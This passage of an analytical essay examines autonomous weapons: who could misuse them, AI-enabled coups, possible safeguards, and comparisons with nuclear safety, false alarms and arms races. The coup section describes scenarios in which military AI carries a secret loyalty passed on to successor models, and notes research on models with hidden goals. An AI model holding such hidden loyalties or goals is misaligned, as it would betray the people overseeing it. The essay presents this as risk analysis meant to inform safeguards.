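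No army appears to have published such a comparison. Jason Matheny (2024), then head of RAND, called the empirical work on error rates "mixed". He said some analyses had found that autonomous weapons would probably miss less often and cause fewer civilian casualties, but it was very hard to know what future weapons would be like. A report on The Republic of Agora (2025) found that the Pentagon did not appear to be developing the tools needed to assess the accuracy of AI-enabled weapons systematically. The figures that Ukraine's defence ministry and drone makers have released cover successful strikes. If an operator or the software picks the wrong vehicle, a drone that hits what it aims at five times as often is also more likely to hit that vehicle, and nobody has published how often this happens.

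## Who could misuse autonomous weapons, and what would stop them

Better target recognition would prevent some accidents, but it would not stop a user who wants to kill the wrong people. Such users include governments that attack civilians in war, rulers who turn weapons on their own people, and terrorists, criminals and assassins. A sceptic can point out that all of them already kill with guns, bombs and piloted drones, so autonomy may change little.

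Whether the sceptic is right depends on what each potential misuser lacks. An attack with a piloted drone requires a working link to the drone, a trained pilot and someone willing to kill. An autonomous weapon needs neither the link nor the pilot, and it lets one willing person launch many attacks. Armies at war and terrorist groups seldom lack people willing to kill, but rulers facing an uprising sometimes do.

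### Governments that attack civilians

Governments have become more violent towards civilians with little use of autonomous weapons. *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), a review by the conflict-monitoring organisation ACLED, attributes 35% of the world's violence against civilians in 2025 to state forces, up from 20% in 2020. In Sudan's civil war, drones killed at least 880 civilians between January and April 2026, more than 80% of the civilian victims recorded in those months, according to a UN count cited in El Periódico's *Drones, guerrillas, narcos y terroristas* (2026). The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) reports ACLED's count of at least 2,670 drone deaths there in 2025, including combatants. Drone deaths rose by 600% that year and drone attacks by 81%, so the average attack killed almost four times as many people as in 2024. Neither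 outlet reports that these drones chose their own targets.

The sceptic is therefore right that a government that wants to kill civilians doesn't need autonomy, though autonomy would still help. Jamming would protect a town less well, and a shortage of pilots would no longer limit the number of attacks. The government could also call a deliberate attack a malfunction, and outsiders would find that hard to disprove.

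Human Rights Watch (2012) objected that machines lack the human qualities that help restrain soldiers from killing civilians. In 2020 it relayed a warning from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and his colleagues that autonomous weapons would be more likely to carry out unlawful orders if somebody programmed them to. Bogosian replies that machines would not rape anyone or commit the small cruelties that soldiers commit without orders. An army of machines would probably commit fewer crimes against its government's wishes and more crimes that its government wanted, so the effect on civilians would depend on the government.

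### When soldiers refuse to shoot

Bogosian thinks autonomous weapons are more likely to do good than harm, but he concluded that people who worry about them should pay less attention to accidents and more to who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle. He considers that question more important and more neglected. In Armenia in 2018, and in the Sudanese revolution that began the same year, some soldiers broke with the government and helped the opposition. In 2019 Bolivia's police and army pushed President Evo Morales out of office. A ruler with weapons that always obeyed him might have kept power in any of these crises. An article quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Stopping killer robots and other future threats* (2015) warned that tyrants could use autonomous weapons on their people when soldiers refused.

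Autonomous weapons would make soldiers' refusal a weaker check on a ruler, even if he still needed some people to arm, transport and launch them. Suppose a crackdown needs twenty military units, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If the units decide independently, the chance that all twenty obey is about 12%. If machines reduce the number of units needed to three, that chance rises to about 73%. These numbers are invented, and real units don't decide independently, because soldiers watch what other soldiers do. But a ruler who needs only three units can also pick the three most loyal ones, which makes refusal even less likely. Piloted drones help him less, since their pilots can see the crowd on a screen and refuse to fire.

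Autonomous weapons would not have to be very sophisticated to be misused. Human Rights Watch opposes using them against demonstrations partly because they would struggle to tell peaceful protesters from violent ones. That is a good reason for a police force that wants to obey the law not to use them, but a ruler who is willing to fire on everyone in a square doesn't need weapons that can make that distinction.

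The strongest counterargument is that rulers have rarely lacked people willing to kill for them. Bogosian suspects that autonomous weapons would have changed little in the Holocaust or Stalin's purges, because the people who carried them out were unlikely to object. In 2025, according to ACLED, Myanmar's military committed nearly a third of all violence by state forces against their own citizens, so enough of its soldiers evidently still obey orders.

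Bogosian adds that automation could weaken a regime in other ways. He cites research finding that mechanised armies did worse against insurgents, apparently because troops in armoured vehicles alienate the population. An automated army also employs fewer soldiers, and an automatic gun built to shoot down missiles cannot guard a palace against a crowd as the crew of a manual anti-aircraft gun can. He found only weak reasons to think rebellion would become harder overall, though he saw a serious risk of extreme autocracy in the worst case. He later accepted that liberal states would be less likely to use such weapons for internal policing, so any gain in stability would go mostly to bad regimes.

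These are good reasons to doubt that obedient machines would make massacres more common on average. They are less reassuring when a regime is close to falling, because a few units refusing orders, or a few obedient weapons, can then decide the outcome. The fear of refusal probably also deters rulers from giving some orders, though nobody can count how many.

### Coups with machines in place of soldiers

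Soldiers' refusal also protects elected governments. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies rarely see even an attempt, because their soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Forethought fears that a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could stage a coup with machines instead of relying on soldiers. The plotters would not have to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces could be kept from intervening.

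In the simplest version, the machines openly obey one person. Forethought describes a scenario in which an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief has a legitimate reason to ask for obedience, so the robots could be trained this way without anyone planning a coup at the time.

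Some other forms of misuse need more secrecy or skill. A developer might give the machines a secret loyalty, so that they appeared to serve the army but would obey somebody else when it mattered. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, one compromised generation could pass the loyalty on to the next. Plotters might instead hack an army's machines, or use automated factories to build their own force before anyone noticed.

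The open version seems most plausible because it needs only ordinary political pressure. Researchers have built AI models with goals that stay hidden until the models can act on them, but Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover.

These scenarios are fictional and assume AI far beyond that of 2025, including robots that can completely replace soldiers. AI has advanced quickly since then, especially at writing software. But the drones in Ukraine can't arrest a minister, search a building or run a checkpoint, and a new regime would need somebody to do all of these. Firing on protesters takes much less technology than replacing an army, so repression is probably a nearer danger than a fully automated coup.

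### Should a weapon be able to refuse orders?

The Future of Life Institute recognises that weapons able to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers are supposed to, would preserve a barrier to atrocities, but that commanders may lose control of them. Commanders have understandable reasons to prefer obedience. According to Forethought, existing military AI only follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. To help prevent a coup, a machine would sometimes have to refuse an order that a general insisted was legal, and few officers would trust its judgement.

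Engineers could avoid part of the dilemma by designing a weapon that can refuse orders to attack but must always obey orders to stop. Its disobedience would then never start any shooting. But a weapon that wrongly refused to attack might leave soldiers undefended, and an enemy could learn what makes it refuse. Plotters who got hold of the stop order could also use it to disarm the forces protecting the government.

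The law will not always settle what an autonomous weapon should do. Suppose a president sends troops to surround parliament and a court declares the order illegal. Human soldiers would disagree about whom to obey, which might be enough to stall the coup. Machines with the same software would all make the same decision. They would all refuse if their developers had chosen the right rule, which is better protection than any human army offers, but they would all obey if the developers had chosen the wrong one.

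Bogosian proposes a simpler rule, that autonomous weapons must always refuse to target their own country's people. But a weapon can't identify citizens, so in practice engineers would probably have to stop it from working inside the country's borders. A country under invasion, like Ukraine, has to fight inside its own borders, so someone would need the power to lift the limit, and a ruler would want that power for himself.

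Forethought's better proposal is to divide control so that no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials or need the approval of several senior ones, perhaps with a veto for judges. People would then decide whether to refuse, so no machine would have to interpret the constitution. Officials couldn't approve every shot at an incoming missile, but they could approve sending armed machines into a city. The weakness is that a ruler may appoint all the officials himself.

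Forethought also recommends buying military AI from several independent suppliers, so that a secret loyalty built in by one developer would affect only part of the force. This would also make common-mode failures less damaging. Independent auditors would check for hidden loyalties, but to do that well they would need the training data and code, which companies may not want to hand over.

### Armed groups, criminals and assassins

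Armed groups have taken up drones very quickly, but nobody appears to have documented such a group using a weapon that chose its own target. ACLED records 469 non-state armed groups that used drones in attacks in the five years to 2025, 58 of them for the first time that year. ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, reports nearly 60 drone attacks by insurgents in Africa in 2025, almost triple the number in 2024.

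In Colombia the rise has been even steeper. According to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026), ACLED recorded one drone attack there in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. The defence ministry counted 0, 61 and 333 in the same years. Global Voices' *The technological transformation of Colombia's armed conflict* (2026) describes these drones as modified commercial models that do not use AI.

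An attack described as a "swarm" may not involve autonomous drones. In March 2026 the Azawad Liberation Front, a rebel group in Mali, sent about 25 drones against a military camp at Gao airport. Lyammouri and Milnes (2026), in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, call this a swarm because of the number of drones, but say it does not meet NATO's definition, which requires the drones to be autonomous and to communicate with one another in flight. They studied 245 drone incidents in seven African countries since September 2023 and attribute the more precise attacks to the skill of human operators. The share of operators with only basic skills fell from about 71% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, and groups that can train pilots this quickly have less need for autonomy.

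These counts can't rule out an autonomous attack, because a record of a drone strike on a base doesn't usually show how the drone was steered. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia needed the wreckage to find that out.

Armed groups use AI for advice. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), which Homeland Security Newswire republished in part, draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group. They told Juelich that the group had used AI chatbots since 2023, and that the chatbots had played an important part in learning to arm drones. Juelich also reports that the Houthis used an AI coding tool to write guidance software for a rocket. The Boko Haram evidence depends on the memories of former members, but it suggests that such groups are eager to use AI when it helps them. Neither case is evidence of autonomous weapons, because a fighter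 who gets advice from a chatbot still chooses the target, and guidance software can steer a rocket to a place that a person has chosen.

Forecasters disagree about how terrorists will use AI. A 2021 UN report, summarised in Koithara's *UN says terrorist use of AI is 'very likely'*, included autonomous weapons among the possible uses. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects subtler effects, mainly on propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning. This fits a senior official's statement to the United Nations Security Council in 2026 that extremists increasingly use AI to radicalise and recruit people. Broekaret and Clarke describe a conventional wisdom that extremists almost always outpace the security services in using new technology. That seems true of piloted drones, but not yet of autonomous ones, which armies used first.

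The sceptic's objection is strong for a single assassination. Bogosian argues that a killer would find it cheaper, easier and more reliable to fly the drone himself. Even then the attack can fail. El Periódico notes that President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela escaped unhurt when drones exploded near him in 2018, as did Sudan's leader, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, in a drone attack in 2024. Autonomy might help against a politician protected by jamming, but bodyguards, vehicles and walls would still be in the way.

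The objection is weaker for a small group that wants to carry out many attacks at once, because its number of pilots would no longer limit how many it could launch. This is why some campaigners fear that terrorists could one day use autonomous drones for mass killing.

### What safeguards could stop

A safeguard only restrains people who can't remove it, so measures that stop a thief may do nothing to stop the government that owns the weapon.

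| Safeguard | Government attacking civilians | Ruler attacking his own people | Armed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Effective if it must import and suppliers agree | Effective on the same conditions | Little effect on home-built drones |
| Locks for authorised users | No effect, as it holds the keys | Some effect if several people hold the keys | Could make captured weapons useless |
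| Limits on targets and places | No effect if it sets them | Some effect if he can't change them alone | Could restrict captured weapons |
| Logs | May provide evidence afterwards | May provide evidence afterwards | Little effect, as home-built drones need not keep any |
| Control of components | Raises costs and causes delays | Raises costs and causes delays | Little effect on small purchases |

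Export controls work best on large finished weapons, because few factories make them. But the controls do little when the government that issues the export licences wants the sale to go ahead. The Independent reports ACLED's finding that Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt supply drone technology to Sudan's army, while networks linked to the United Arab Emirates supply its enemy, the Rapid Support Forces. Armed groups also supply one another without licences. ADF Magazine reports that the Somali group al-Shabaab received large shipments of weapons, including drones, from the Houthis in early 2026.

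Components are even harder to control. The small Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone starts at $249 and is sold to students and startups, according to Hindustan Times. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that Nvidia does not sell it in Russia but that it is available on resale markets. Nvidia told reporters that it can't track each device after a sale. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found the same kind of computer in a new Russian cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025, well after Western governments had restricted such exports. Ukrainian authorities say about 60% of the foreign parts in Russian weapons arrive through China.

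Controls can still make these parts more expensive and large orders easier to spot, but they can hardly stop small purchases of parts that hobbyists also use. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) found that commercial parts and freely shared know-how had helped armed groups in Myanmar adopt drones rapidly. Bogosian concluded that banning armies from having autonomous weapons would do little to prevent drone terrorism, because terrorists could adapt civilian technology. He is probably right about the hardware. He also doubted that terrorists would get hold of military targeting software, because he saw no sign of Syrian insurgents, or anyone else, using pirated copies of foreign military programs. That is less reassuring now that armies run such software on cheap civilian computers rather than specialised military equipment.

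A weapon that works only with a code from an authorised user is of little use to a group that captures it, and encryption makes the weapon's software harder to copy. Juelich's interviewees said that Boko Haram had already used AI to help it operate captured weapons. Armies may resist such locks, because a soldier whose code fails in battle can't defend himself. Locks also don't stop a group from building a drone from unlocked parts.

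Limits on targets and places have a similar weakness. A map boundary, like the one that confined the Swedish test drone in Amir's report, helps a careful user avoid accidents, but a user who wants to attack a city can draw the boundary around it. To prevent misuse, someone other than the buyer, such as the manufacturer or the exporting government, has to set the limit, and the buyer must be unable to change it. Few armies would want a weapon whose foreign supplier could decide where it worked.

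Logs can make it harder to pass off a deliberate attack as a malfunction, though they can't stop the attack. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, an opinion piece that treats deliberate attacks on civilians as the gravest danger, calls for international rules on incident reports and forensic investigations. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the drone's memory only because nobody had encrypted it. Encryption that protects software from theft would also hide evidence from victims unless an independent body held a key, which a government planning to kill civilians would be unlikely to provide.

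Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards against a coup. It still expects them to help, because some leaders might seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and because removing a safeguard could alert others with the power to object. This seems right for countries with working courts, parliaments and a free press. In a dictatorship there may be nobody left to object, so more depends on what foreign suppliers and the engineers who build the weapons decide to do.

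## How far the comparison with early nuclear weapons holds

The comparison between autonomous weapons and early nuclear weapons combines five claims: that both went into service before engineers understood how they might fail, that false alarms can set both off, that both can kill on a huge scale, that both drive arms races, and that both may spread to dangerous people. The first claim, about safety, holds up well. The claim about scale is not yet true, though it is closer to true than sceptics think. Spread is a worse problem for autonomous weapons than for nuclear ones.

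### The "third revolution in warfare"

People who call autonomous weapons the "third revolution in warfare" are usually repeating the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which more than 34,000 people have signed. The signatories wrote that the weapons "have been described as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms", but did not say by whom. Two years later, more than 100 leaders of AI and robotics companies also used the phrase, in a letter that the German broadcaster DW reported.

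The 2015 signatories predicted that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years rather than decades. They wrote that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with them. They expected the weapons would then become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for every significant army to mass-produce, and would reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They did not claim that one such weapon could do as much damage as a nuclear bomb. They also pointed out that, unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no costly or scarce raw materials.

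Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* compares the letter with the manifesto that Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and nine others issued ten years after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which killed over 200,000 people. The AI researchers wrote their letter nine years before the Ukrainian test in which autonomous drones reportedly killed two soldiers. They wrote earlier in the weapons' history than Einstein and Russell did, but had to rely on predictions.

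### Thirty-two accidents and no nuclear explosion

The United States has never set off a nuclear weapon by accident, but it has come close. Reese's *DoD nuclear mishaps* collects official summaries of 32 American accidents between 1950 and 1980, most of them involving aircraft that crashed, caught fire or dropped bombs. The list is incomplete. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a study from the 1970s which found that at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons were involved in incidents of some kind between 1950 and 1968.

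In most accidents of the 1950s, a nuclear explosion was impossible because the capsule of nuclear material was not in the bomb. Later in that decade, designers began to seal the material inside during manufacture. Jason Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, explains that this made weapons quicker to use but left switches and sensors as the main barrier between an accident and a nuclear explosion.

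On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell out. One bomb's parachute opened, and the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms. A single low-voltage switch, still set to "safe", kept the firing signal from reaching the explosives. Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the safety work, later pointed out that crews had flown other bombs with that switch enabled, because of shorted wires or human error. The official summary records only that no explosion occurred.

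Five years later, on 17 January 1966, a B-52 with four bombs collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares in Spain. When two of the bombs hit the ground, their conventional explosive went off and scattered radioactive material. The Americans removed about 1,400 tons of soil and plants. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule in Greenland, and fire destroyed its four bombs. The next day, the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air.

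Thirty-one of the 32 accidents had happened by the spring of 1968, and only one happened in the following twelve years. The number probably fell because bombers spent less time in the air with nuclear weapons on board, though some later accidents may be missing from the list. Better safety devices cannot explain much of the drop, because engineers had only begun to develop them. An army that worries about its autonomous weapons could likewise reduce accidents quickly by changing where and when it uses them, without waiting for a better design.

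None of the 32 accidents with nuclear weapons, then an immature technology, produced a nuclear explosion, but this is weak evidence that the risk was low. At 95% confidence, the record is compatible with a chance of up to about 9% in each accident. The evidence is weaker still because many of the bombs had no nuclear material in them.

### Always when ordered and never otherwise

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never go off otherwise. Weaver calls this the "always/never" problem. The two demands conflict because any device that can block an accidental explosion can also block an intended one.

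Suppose a bomb can explode only if every switch in a row closes. Each switch has a 1% chance of closing by mistake in a crash and a 1% chance of staying open when the crew wants it closed. With one switch, the chance of an explosion in a crash is 1 in 100, and the bomb works 99% of the time. With three independent switches, the chance of an explosion in a crash falls to 1 in a million, but the bomb works only 97% of the time. When Sandia's engineers wanted to add a sensor switch to missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that it would make the warheads less reliable.

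Engineers developed several devices to meet both demands. A Department of Defense safety manual also lists coded control systems, which guard against misuse as well as accidents.

| Device | What it does in a nuclear weapon | Nearest equivalent in an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| One-point safety | Keeps a blast that starts at one point from causing a nuclear explosion, which needs the explosive to fire evenly all round | None, since the explosive is the whole warhead |
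| Strong link | Stays open until it receives a complex signal that no accident is likely to imitate | A switch that arms the warhead only after a deliberate launch |
| Weak link | Fails early in a fire, so that the weapon is dead before the strong link gives way | Software that disarms the weapon if its camera or navigation fails |
| Coded lock | Keeps the weapon from arming without a code from someone in authority | The same kind of lock |

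For years officials did not agree on how safe nuclear weapons needed to be. One Defense Department study assumed that the public would accept nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters. It proposed limiting the yearly chance of an accidental explosion to 1 in 100,000 for a hydrogen bomb and 1 in 125 for an atomic bomb.

In March 1968 Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set the limits that American designers still use. Before the weapon receives the signal that prepares it for arming, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion must not exceed:

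- one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime, in normal conditions
- one in a million in each accident, such as a crash or a fire

*The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) defines an explosion here as a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT. If each of the 32 accidents had involved one weapon that just met the second limit, the chance of a nuclear explosion in at least one of them would have been about 1 in 31,000.

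Engineers can't confirm a one-in-a-million failure limit by testing whole weapons, because they would need about 3 million trials without a failure to be 95% confident. Wolfgang notes that even far fewer tests would use up more parts than the factories would ever make. Engineers instead combine two subsystems, each shown in about 3,000 trials to fail no more than once in 1,000 times. Multiplying the two chances gives one in a million, but the calculation holds only if nothing can defeat both subsystems at once.

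Walske's limits came 23 years after the first bomb, a delay that advocates of early planning can cite. The military was also slow to adopt the new devices. Weaver reports that only half of the American stockpile had the full set of protections by 1990. *Nuclear weapon safety*, which summarises an expert panel's findings, says that the military would have to modify or retire most of the weapons then in the stockpile to meet modern criteria.

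### Whether autonomous weapons could have such a limit

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for designs that make failures less likely but sets no maximum probability of failure. It relies on a less exact standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, observed that the military had not formally defined what this required. Particular weapons may have unpublished numerical limits on failure.

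Walske's approach would work well for an autonomous weapon before launch. Designers could set a maximum chance that a drone arms itself in storage or in a truck, and use strong and weak links to stay within it. The problem is different after launch, because an autonomous weapon has to attack some of the things it encounters and leave the others alone, whereas a nuclear weapon is safe as long as it does nothing.

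The signal that opens a strong link is also designed to be unlike anything a fire, a crash or a power cable could produce. For an autonomous weapon, the signal to attack is the sight of a target. A civilian truck may resemble a military one, and an enemy can build a decoy. Designers can't choose what a target looks like, so they can't make it as distinctive as the strong link's electrical signal.

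Combining independent subsystems is harder too. A manufacturer could require two recognition programs to agree before an attack, but the same unfamiliar scene might fool both if they were trained on the same pictures. A camera and a radar would be more independent, though a good decoy could still deceive both.

Developers can measure common errors in autonomous weapons much better than the early bomb designers could in theirs. Sandia's engineers found that too few nuclear weapons had been in accidents for anyone to calculate how the rest would behave, whereas a drone's software can go through a hundred thousand simulated or real encounters without destroying anything. It would still be very hard to demonstrate that a weapon meets a limit of one error in a million encounters, but a limit of one in 1,000 would be much easier to test.

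The comparison is fair on safety because in both cases armies put a weapon into service before anyone could say how often it would fail, and had reasons to resist safeguards that might stop it from working. The technical problem is harder for autonomous weapons because they must distinguish between targets, but a single failure does far less damage than a nuclear one.

### False alarms

On 9 November 1979, warning screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software that simulated an attack had somehow reached the live displays during a test, and nobody could reproduce the fault exactly. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. According to a later summary by the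 Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. There was no attack, and other warning systems had reported no launches.

The following June, a NORAD computer began sending messages in which the missile count, normally 000, contained 2s. Bomber crews started their engines. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, though engineers could not get the suspect chip to fail again. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that there might be more false alerts but that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible.

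The best-known human safeguard is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when satellites reported five American missiles. The system rated the warning as highly reliable. According to Chatham House, a policy institute in London, Petrov found that rating suspicious, had no confirmation from radar, and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. He reported a false alarm, though he later said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. Reflected sunlight had probably triggered the warning.

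Petrov did not decide alone whether there would be a nuclear war. His superiors would have consulted the Soviet leader, and the warning may have reached the general staff automatically. The Soviets are also thought to have planned to retaliate once an attack had begun, rather than on a warning. But if Petrov had reported the attack as real, his superiors would have had only minutes to find the mistake, at a very tense time. Kania thinks another officer might have trusted the system, and warns that people may question machines less as they grow used to relying on them.

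After each of these alarms, people had some minutes to check it against other evidence. An autonomous weapon without a radio link gives them no chance to do this, so if its software mistakes a bus for a tank, it attacks the bus. Even Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that the Soviet Union developed to retaliate if its leaders were out of contact, relied on a few officers in a bunker to launch the rockets that would pass on the order. The drone in Zaporizhzhia could attack without a similar human step.

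A false alarm is more likely to lead to an attack with autonomous weapons than with early nuclear weapons, but each attack does much less harm. Suppose a nuclear false alarm had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a war that killed 4 billion people. It would cause 4 million deaths on average, as many as a million mistaken drone attacks that each killed four people. Autonomous weapons are more worrying when they operate close to nuclear forces, because even a tiny increase in the chance of nuclear war could cause more deaths on average than the weapons prevent among soldiers.

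### The argument over "Slaughterbots"

In November 2017 campaigners for a ban released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny autonomous drones fall into the hands of terrorists and carry out mass killings. It soon had more than 2 million views. Scharre, who had warned about accidents with autonomous weapons the year before, replied in IEEE Spectrum's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) that the film was good propaganda and a poor argument for a ban. He accepted that the basic technology existed. As Mind Matters (2018) quotes him, he rejected four assumptions:

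- that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction
- that no effective defence against them exists
- that governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists
- that terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his co-authors answered in *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'*. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces their central argument, that a few people could launch "essentially unlimited numbers" of autonomous weapons because the weapons need no individual supervision. Russell and his co-authors called this an inescapable consequence of autonomy. They also pointed out that the Switchblade, a small American drone for attacking people, was already in mass production.

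The argument about supervision is sound, but it proves less than claimed. Even without pilots, someone has to make, store, transport and prepare the drones, which limits their number. The Switchblade shows that an army will buy small lethal drones in quantity, but an operator chooses the Switchblade's targets.

Scharre's doubts about terrorists have held up well. The rebel "swarm" at Gao airport had only about 25 drones, probably flown by human pilots. An attack with hundreds of thousands of drones would be a different kind of undertaking. His confidence that governments can keep weapons away from armed groups looks weaker, since the Houthis have supplied drones to al-Shabaab.

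His first assumption, about governments, is still disputed. Russell told Crowder (2017) that a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, could produce such weapons in less than two years. Nine years later, no government is known to have built a force of tiny drones for killing civilians, though this may be because none wanted to rather than because none could. Russell told Breaking Defense (2019) that the problem with full autonomy was that it creates "cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction"; large machines were never his main worry.

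### Four hundred dollars per death

The Future of Life Institute has tried to estimate what such an attack would cost. It classes a weapon as a weapon of mass destruction if one person with very little support can use it to kill many people. Rifles do not qualify, because firing twice as many takes roughly twice as many soldiers, but a large swarm of autonomous drones could.

The institute assumes that each drone would cost $100 in mass production, that half of them would kill someone, and that delivery would double the cost. If u is the price of a drone, d the multiplier for delivery and s the share of drones that kill, then:

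Cost per death = u × d / s = $100 × 2 / 0.5 = $400

At that price, 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. The institute compares this with a 100-kiloton nuclear strike on San Francisco, which would kill an estimated 200,000 people. It puts the cost of a warhead at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. At $100 million, the strike would cost $500 per death, excluding the billions needed to develop the warhead.

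The assumed price looks too low. The small computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone alone costs more than twice the institute's figure for the whole weapon. *Slaughterbots*-style drones would need a simpler computer, and mass production might make one cheap enough, but nobody has shown this yet. The essay *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* puts the price of the drones that now dominate the fighting in Ukraine at about $500. Most of those drones have human pilots.

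The same essay reports that 75% of drones never reach their targets. The table shows the institute's estimate adjusted for this failure rate, then for the higher price, and finally for a case in which only one drone in twenty kills someone. Every row includes the doubled cost for delivery.

| Price of each drone | Share that kill | Drones for 100,000 deaths | Cost per death | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
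| $100 (the institute's estimate) | 50% | 200,000 | $400 | $40 million |
| $100 | 25% | 400,000 | $800 | $80 million |
| $500 | 25% | 400,000 | $4,000 | $400 million |
| $500 | 5% | 2 million | $20,000 | $2 billion |

The wartime figure could be too low or too high for an attack on a city. Jamming, which stops many drones in Ukraine, would not stop a fully autonomous one. Soldiers in Ukraine also expect drones and defend against them, whereas most cities have no such defences. But some drones that reach their target kill no one, so the share that kill must be lower than the share that arrive.

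The cost per death would also rise as an attack went on, whereas the institute assumed in its estimate that the last drone would be as likely to find a victim as the first. Bogosian pointed out in reply that small drones have a short range, that most people are indoors or in vehicles at any moment, and that the first explosions would warn everyone else. If only 50,000 people in a city were within reach, a million drones could not kill 100,000.

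The institute answered that Bogosian assumed better defences without allowing for better drones, and that protecting every public place would be very expensive. *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* adds that machines that can search inside buildings already exist. They typically cost tens of thousands of dollars, but the author expects much cheaper ones because an attacker's machines would not need to return or tell soldiers from civilians.

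Defenders are at a disadvantage because they must protect a whole city, while an attacker can concentrate on one part of it. Guns and interceptors are hard to use among buildings and crowds, and nets cover only some streets. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who also develops low-cost drones, argued in Lawfare that governments should fund research on defences now so that they can produce them quickly later. But an attacker has to assemble a very large force unnoticed. Readers of the essay on drone weapons objected that such a project would need repeated testing, that intelligence services often catch complicated plots, and that terrorists have simpler ways to kill people.

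A government could afford mass killing even at the higher figures. *Our tiny autonomous killer drone future* quotes a speaker who imagines ten million weapons attacking New York, of which only 5 or 10% would need to find a target. At the institute's price, doubled to cover delivery, the ten million weapons would cost $2 billion. The main obstacles are that the attacker would need an industry capable of making the weapons, a way to use them all at once, and a reason to choose them over bombs or artillery.

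The claim about scale therefore does not hold for existing weapons. One nuclear warhead can destroy a city within minutes, and no known autonomous weapon comes close to that, alone or in a swarm. A government could probably build a swarm that killed thousands, but the estimate of 100,000 deaths for $40 million depends on a favourable answer to every question.

The institute argues more convincingly that if governments built swarms for killing people, they might use them far more readily than nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945. A swarm would leave buildings standing, so its users could occupy the city afterwards. It could also spare children or pick out members of one ethnic group. Its users might therefore feel fewer qualms than they would about a nuclear bomb.

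### Arms racing

The prediction of an arms race has partly come true. Russia and Ukraine are each adding autonomy to their drones to get around the other side's jamming, and each army's improvements push the other to respond. Their race does not show that a global one was inevitable.

The nuclear arms race had a natural limit that the race for autonomous weapons lacks. Once each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked, more warheads gave it little extra protection. Drones are used up every day, and a software advantage may last only until the enemy counters it, so neither side reaches a point where it has enough. Rapid software changes also leave less time to test each version than nuclear designers had, because their weapons stayed much the same for decades.

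Arms control is also harder for autonomous weapons than for nuclear ones. Inspectors can count missiles and bombers, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether their software waits for a person's approval. A government could remove that approval step after the inspectors had left. It could also truthfully say that it was building the drones for ordinary military use, a claim that is harder to make about a nuclear warhead.

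Losing a race to develop autonomous weapons usually has less serious consequences than losing a race for nuclear weapons. A country that falls behind in drones may lose soldiers and territory, but its enemy can't use drones to destroy it within hours. Governments should therefore find it easier to accept some delay for the sake of safety, though an army that is already losing ground may be unwilling to wait.

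### Uranium and software

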